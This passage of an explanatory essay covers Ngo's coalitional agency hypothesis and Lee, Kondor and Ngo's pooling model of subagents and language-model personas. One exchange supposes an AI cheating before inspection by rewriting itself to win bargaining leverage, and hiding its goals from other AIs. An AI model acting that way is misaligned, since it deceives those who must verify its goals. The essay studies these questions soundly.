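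Other simple procedures include giving each member sole charge of one type of decision, picking a member at random to decide, voting between two options, and letting one member choose which other member to delegate to. Ngo likes such procedures because they give members a kind of control that carries over to problems nobody foresaw, whereas an agreement about outcomes would have to cover every situation that might arise. Members could bargain over which procedure to adopt, and in principle could use Nash's solution to choose one. Ngo says he knows of little work on this, and admits that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design and reason about. A voting rule, for example, has no obvious beliefs or goals, so its behaviour is harder to summarise than a utility maximiser's.

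### A market, an auction and a vote

Ngo uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to find something like beliefs and goals in a coalition. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of its predictions come true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that changing the world is easier than changing the prediction. Ngo defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals roughly consistent with one another. A stricter standard of consistency produces smaller subagents.

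When subagents disagree about what will happen, the standard approach is to average their predictions, with more weight on the confident ones. This encourages members to exaggerate. Suppose two members' forecasts count equally, and one thinks the chance of rain is 60% but expects the other to say 20%. She can bring the average to 60% by saying 100%. Ngo would instead use a prediction market, in which members trade claims that pay out if an event happens. A member who thinks a claim is too cheap can expect to profit by buying it, and the market price serves as the coalition's belief.

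For actions, he suggests an auction like the food van's. A member can profit by predicting just one part of a complicated plan, but it needs control over every part to carry the plan out. Ngo says rational members will never bid more than the reward they expect, but a reader pointed out that a member might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

A prediction market can't settle values, because no later event reveals which values were right. Ngo therefore proposes voting, based on Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. In a random ballot, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Because the result depends on chance, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply.

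A random ballot also gives members a reason to compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben have one vote each and three possible holidays, worth

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 |
| Coast | 0 | 10 |
| Lakes | 7 | 7 |

Each expects 5 if they both vote for their favourites, but gets 7 if they both switch to the lakes. Ngo expects members to make many such deals, building up coalitions within coalitions.

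But the deal is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben keeps his promise to vote for the lakes but Ana votes for the mountains, she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and he expects only 3.5. The ballot gives members no reason to hide their favourites, but it doesn't make them keep bargains they struck before the vote. So the parliament also has the problem of the loser who breaks the deal. Another weakness, which Ngo mentions, is that members may start from extreme positions to win concessions for abandoning them.

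Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases arrive at something like this mixture of market, auction and vote. As support, he cites Critch's result that members should bet their influence on their disagreements about the future. That result fits the market, but Ngo doesn't settle whether members could turn market profits into votes. If they could, the coalition's values would shift towards those of its best forecasters, making its goals less stable than if vote shares were fixed.

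### Does an efficient coalition have to merge?

One reader thought Ngo had misjudged what people with linear utility would accept. Suppose Alice and Bob each have £60 a week to spend on cake. Each week, a cake costs £10 to deliver to one of them and £12 to the other, and each is equally likely to get the lower price. If they buy separately, each gets six cakes at the lower price or five at the higher, an average of 5.5 a week. A merged agent that weighted them equally would spend all £120 on twelve cakes for whoever had the lower price that week. Each would then average six cakes a week, so both should welcome the merger, even though one of them would get no cake in any given week.

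Ngo accepted the arithmetic but thought the deal would fail in less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob could each gain by misstating delivery costs. If it became clear that cakes for Bob would always cost more, Bob would never get another one and would want to leave. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her.

Another reader argued more generally that two agents would merge if they could do so in a way that was better for both, so they should end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal agreements. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, as with Mira's randomised plans. Where the frontier is curved, the weights determine the result, and the merged agent is an ordinary utility maximiser. Where it is straight, as it is when both agents' utilities are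 linear in cake, they may first have to toss a coin to decide which utility maximiser to become. The reader expected frontiers to usually be curved, because realistic agents care about things other than cake.

Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions alone, their actions will sometimes clash. Ana may book a flight on the same day that Ben books a train. They would avoid this waste if Ana made every decision and gave Ben's interests their due weight. But once she had that power, nothing would make her keep considering his interests, so he would refuse. Countries likewise put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition because it lets rival groups trust the system. Ngo is interested in coalitions that the existing members could build, and he thinks Pareto-optimality is the wrong standard for them.

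The two positions are closer than they look. Both described what members would choose, but the reader assumed that members could make any agreement and rely on it, and Ngo assumed that they couldn't. How far real members should merge therefore depends largely on how easily they can check each other's goals and enforce their agreements.

This may be easier for AI systems than for people. A third reader described how one AI could prove to another which program it runs. Together they would supervise the construction of a replacement that runs the program, and the original AI would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo replied that this helps only if the goals are written explicitly in the program, which they aren't in a neural network. An AI could also cheat before the inspection. For example, it might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rewrite itself to make the claim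 true and strengthen its bargaining position.

Readers suggested that negotiators could examine each AI's training records, or that AIs might learn to show each other their internal workings. Ngo doubted that an AI could reliably work out the goals of an equally intelligent AI, because the other AI could put as much intelligence into hiding them.

The same reader worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge and others can't, people and AIs with messier goals may simplify them to join the winning coalition before they understand what they want. Ngo took this seriously, though he thought it mattered more that goals be simple and easy to read than that they take the form of a utility function. He compared such mergers to royal marriages, which could unite kingdoms because a country's many interests had been reduced to those of its rulers. He was hopeful that agents would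 coordinate to avoid competing to simplify their goals, since few of them would want simpler ones. If they failed, the coalition's goals would change because its members' goals had changed, even if every member's influence stayed the same.

### Rule by a random leader

In a separate exchange, a critic argued that a coalition that uses Nash bargaining is inherently unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random and the coalition would then maximise only that member's utility.

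Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. This is true when members have much to gain from compromise. In the original cake example, a random leader would keep the whole cake, so Alice and Bob would each have an expected utility of 15, compared with 20 from an even split. If their utility were linear in the amount of cake, they would lose nothing by choosing a leader at random, since each would expect half a cake either way.

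Ngo conceded that coalitions may collapse into rule by one member, as countries often fall into dictatorship. But he thought dictatorships tend to be overtaken by other countries. Another reader replied that this would hold only until machines can do most human work, when dictatorships would become competitive again. Ngo's point about coalitions is that competition may favour those that share power in the long run, even if any particular one is likely to collapse.

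He also gave a reason besides trust for keeping members separate, which is that they may understand the world through different concepts. One member may produce a clever, convoluted plan, and another may be unable to find the flaw but have a rule of thumb suggesting that the plan will fail. A decision procedure can give that warning a vote, while a merger that translates everything into the planner's concepts may lose it. A strong chess program can safely ignore rules of thumb because it calculates so many lines of play. Ngo thinks that an agent able to plan that well in the real world would behave much like a single utility maximiser, but that agents will remain better described as coalitions until well past human intelligence. The critic later came to doubt that the standard theory of ideal reasoning was complete, but still wasn't convinced that coalitional agency was the way forward.

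### Pooling probabilities

Jan Kulveit looks for agency in both a system and its parts, and wants a theory of hierarchical agency that treats them as the same kind of object. The same description could then fit how people form a company and how companies form an industry. Ngo also wants such a theory and calls it scale-free. One reader doubted that it exists, and argued that the parts of an animal survive or die together, so evolution pushes them to cooperate much more than it pushes separate animals to, which makes the individual a special level.

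Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, take a step towards such a theory by treating both a coalition and its members as probability distributions. Each member gives a nonzero probability to every outcome on a finite list, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. The idea comes partly from active inference, in which an agent predicts what it wants to bring about. It also reflects how developers train language models, by rewarding them for giving a high log probability to their training text.

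A coalition can combine its members' distributions in two main ways. Linear pooling takes their weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z

The weights β₁ and β₂ sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Logarithmic pooling results from adding the members' weighted utilities and converting the sum back into probabilities. It also gives members something like a veto, because a very low probability from one member lowers the product however much another member likes the outcome.

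Lee and his co-authors measure whether a member benefits by its welfare gap,

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

A member's gap is its expected utility under the coalition's distribution minus its expected utility under its own distribution. A positive gap means the member does better in the coalition.

For example, suppose two members with equal weights agree that outcome A is by far the best but disagree about B and C.

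| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Second member | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With logarithmic pooling, each member gains about 0.006. Each member's second choice becomes less likely and its last choice more likely, but A also becomes slightly more likely, which is just enough to compensate. With linear pooling, A's probability doesn't change, and each member loses about 0.017.

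Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot benefit one member without harming another. A linear pool is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it act alone, so this result is another argument against choosing a leader at random.

They also prove that, with only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit one of two disagreeing members without making the other worse off. Suppose one member gives outcome A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the pool gives A about 0.79. Both members want A to be as likely as possible, so the first gains about 0.08 and the second loses about 0.25. The pooled probability always lies between the members' own probabilities, so the more confident member loses whenever they favour the same outcome. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, both can gain, as the table shows.

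Pooling does not always let every member gain, though. Suppose one member gives A a probability of 0.9 and B and C 0.05 each, while the other gives B 0.9 and A and C 0.05 each. The first gains only if the pool gives A more than 0.9, and the second only if it gives B more than 0.9, so no choice of weights lets both gain.

The welfare gap is a questionable guide to whether a member should join a coalition. In the table, the first member would gain about 0.28 if A were certain, which is 50 times what it gains from pooling. It could get this alone by always acting to bring about A. The theory rules this out by assuming that a lone member acts according to its own distribution, even though its utility function would favour acting more decisively.

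### When the whole gains and a part loses

Lee and colleagues prove that when a coalition's members have members of their own, what benefits a member does not necessarily benefit its parts.

Suppose the first member in the table is itself a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted parts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious part | 0.925 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| Bold part | 0.709 | 0.055 | 0.236 |

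The cautious part strongly dislikes C, and the bold part rather likes it. Replacing the first member with these two parts, each with half its weight, doesn't change the larger coalition's distribution. The first member still gains 0.006, but compared with acting alone, the cautious part loses about 0.18 and the bold part gains about 0.23. Most of the cautious part's loss comes from sharing the first member with the bold part. It loses a further 0.03 when the first member joins the second, because C then becomes more likely.

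A company's board may welcome a merger that its safety department has good reason to resist. So even if every member of a coalition is content, parts within those members may want to undo it. Showing that every member gains therefore doesn't show that the coalition will last.

It is also hard to identify a coalition's members. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different members, with almost any weights. So, as with veto committees, an observer who knows exactly how a system behaves at one moment can't infer its members from that behaviour.

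### Personas in language models

The best-known application of the theory is to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into hostility. To suggest a possible mechanism, Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas and ask what happens if a benevolent persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same.

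Suppose, as a simplified case, that the benevolent persona pushes behaviour one unit in a good direction, a hostile one pushes it one unit in the opposite direction, and a neutral one has no effect. If the benevolent persona's weight rises by 0.10 but overall behaviour can move by at most 0.02, the hostile persona's weight must rise by at least 0.08, and the neutral persona's weight must fall to offset both increases.

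The result depends heavily on the limit on overall change. If behaviour could move by 0.10, the hostile persona wouldn't need to gain any weight. With several benevolent personas, one could gain weight at another's expense. Developers often limit how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour, which gives the assumption some support, but training a model to be more helpful is usually meant to change what it does.

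They also prove that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the chance of bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent persona alone. This is because the hostile persona may give developers a new direction in which to push the model. The proof holds both strategies to the same limit on change, but it doesn't count any change or harm from bringing out the hostile persona. Both results are approximations for small changes.

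Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline. It shows how weights would have to behave if a model were such a pool of personas. They don't claim to have found these personas in any real model, and the components in their equations need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a character.

### What a proof of stability would need

The pooling theory analyses a system at one moment, with given members and weights. One theorem does concern small changes. If a distribution can be split into members who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it. But the proof adjusts the members to fit the new distribution. It shows that some coalition whose members all gain could produce the new behaviour, but it doesn't show that the original members would still gain from it. The persona result changes the weights, but it assumes the increase in the benevolent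 persona's weight without explaining its cause.

Ngo describes his proposal as vague and tentative, and he does not prove that members would choose its mixture of procedures or keep to it. A proof would first need a rule for how members' influence changes as they win bets, lose auctions and trade votes. It would then have to show that no member does better by lying, breaking a deal or leaving, even after it has lost a toss and knows it has nothing more to gain. Ben's ticket and Ana's vote for the mountains show how easily this condition can fail, even when everyone welcomed the arrangement at the start.

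The proof would also have to cover changes in the members. As an agent learns new concepts, its parts may come to want different things, and some may split or merge. If the members can vote to change the voting rule, the proof would have to cover those votes too. Because a member may gain at the expense of its own parts, the proof would have to hold at every level of the coalition, or show why discontented parts at lower levels can't disrupt the levels above them.

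Even then, the proof might show only that the procedure lasts. A parliament can keep the same voting rule for a century while its policies change completely. To show that a coalition's goals are also stable, one would need a limit on how far the votes can shift, or at least a rule that the members accept at the start for when they can shift.
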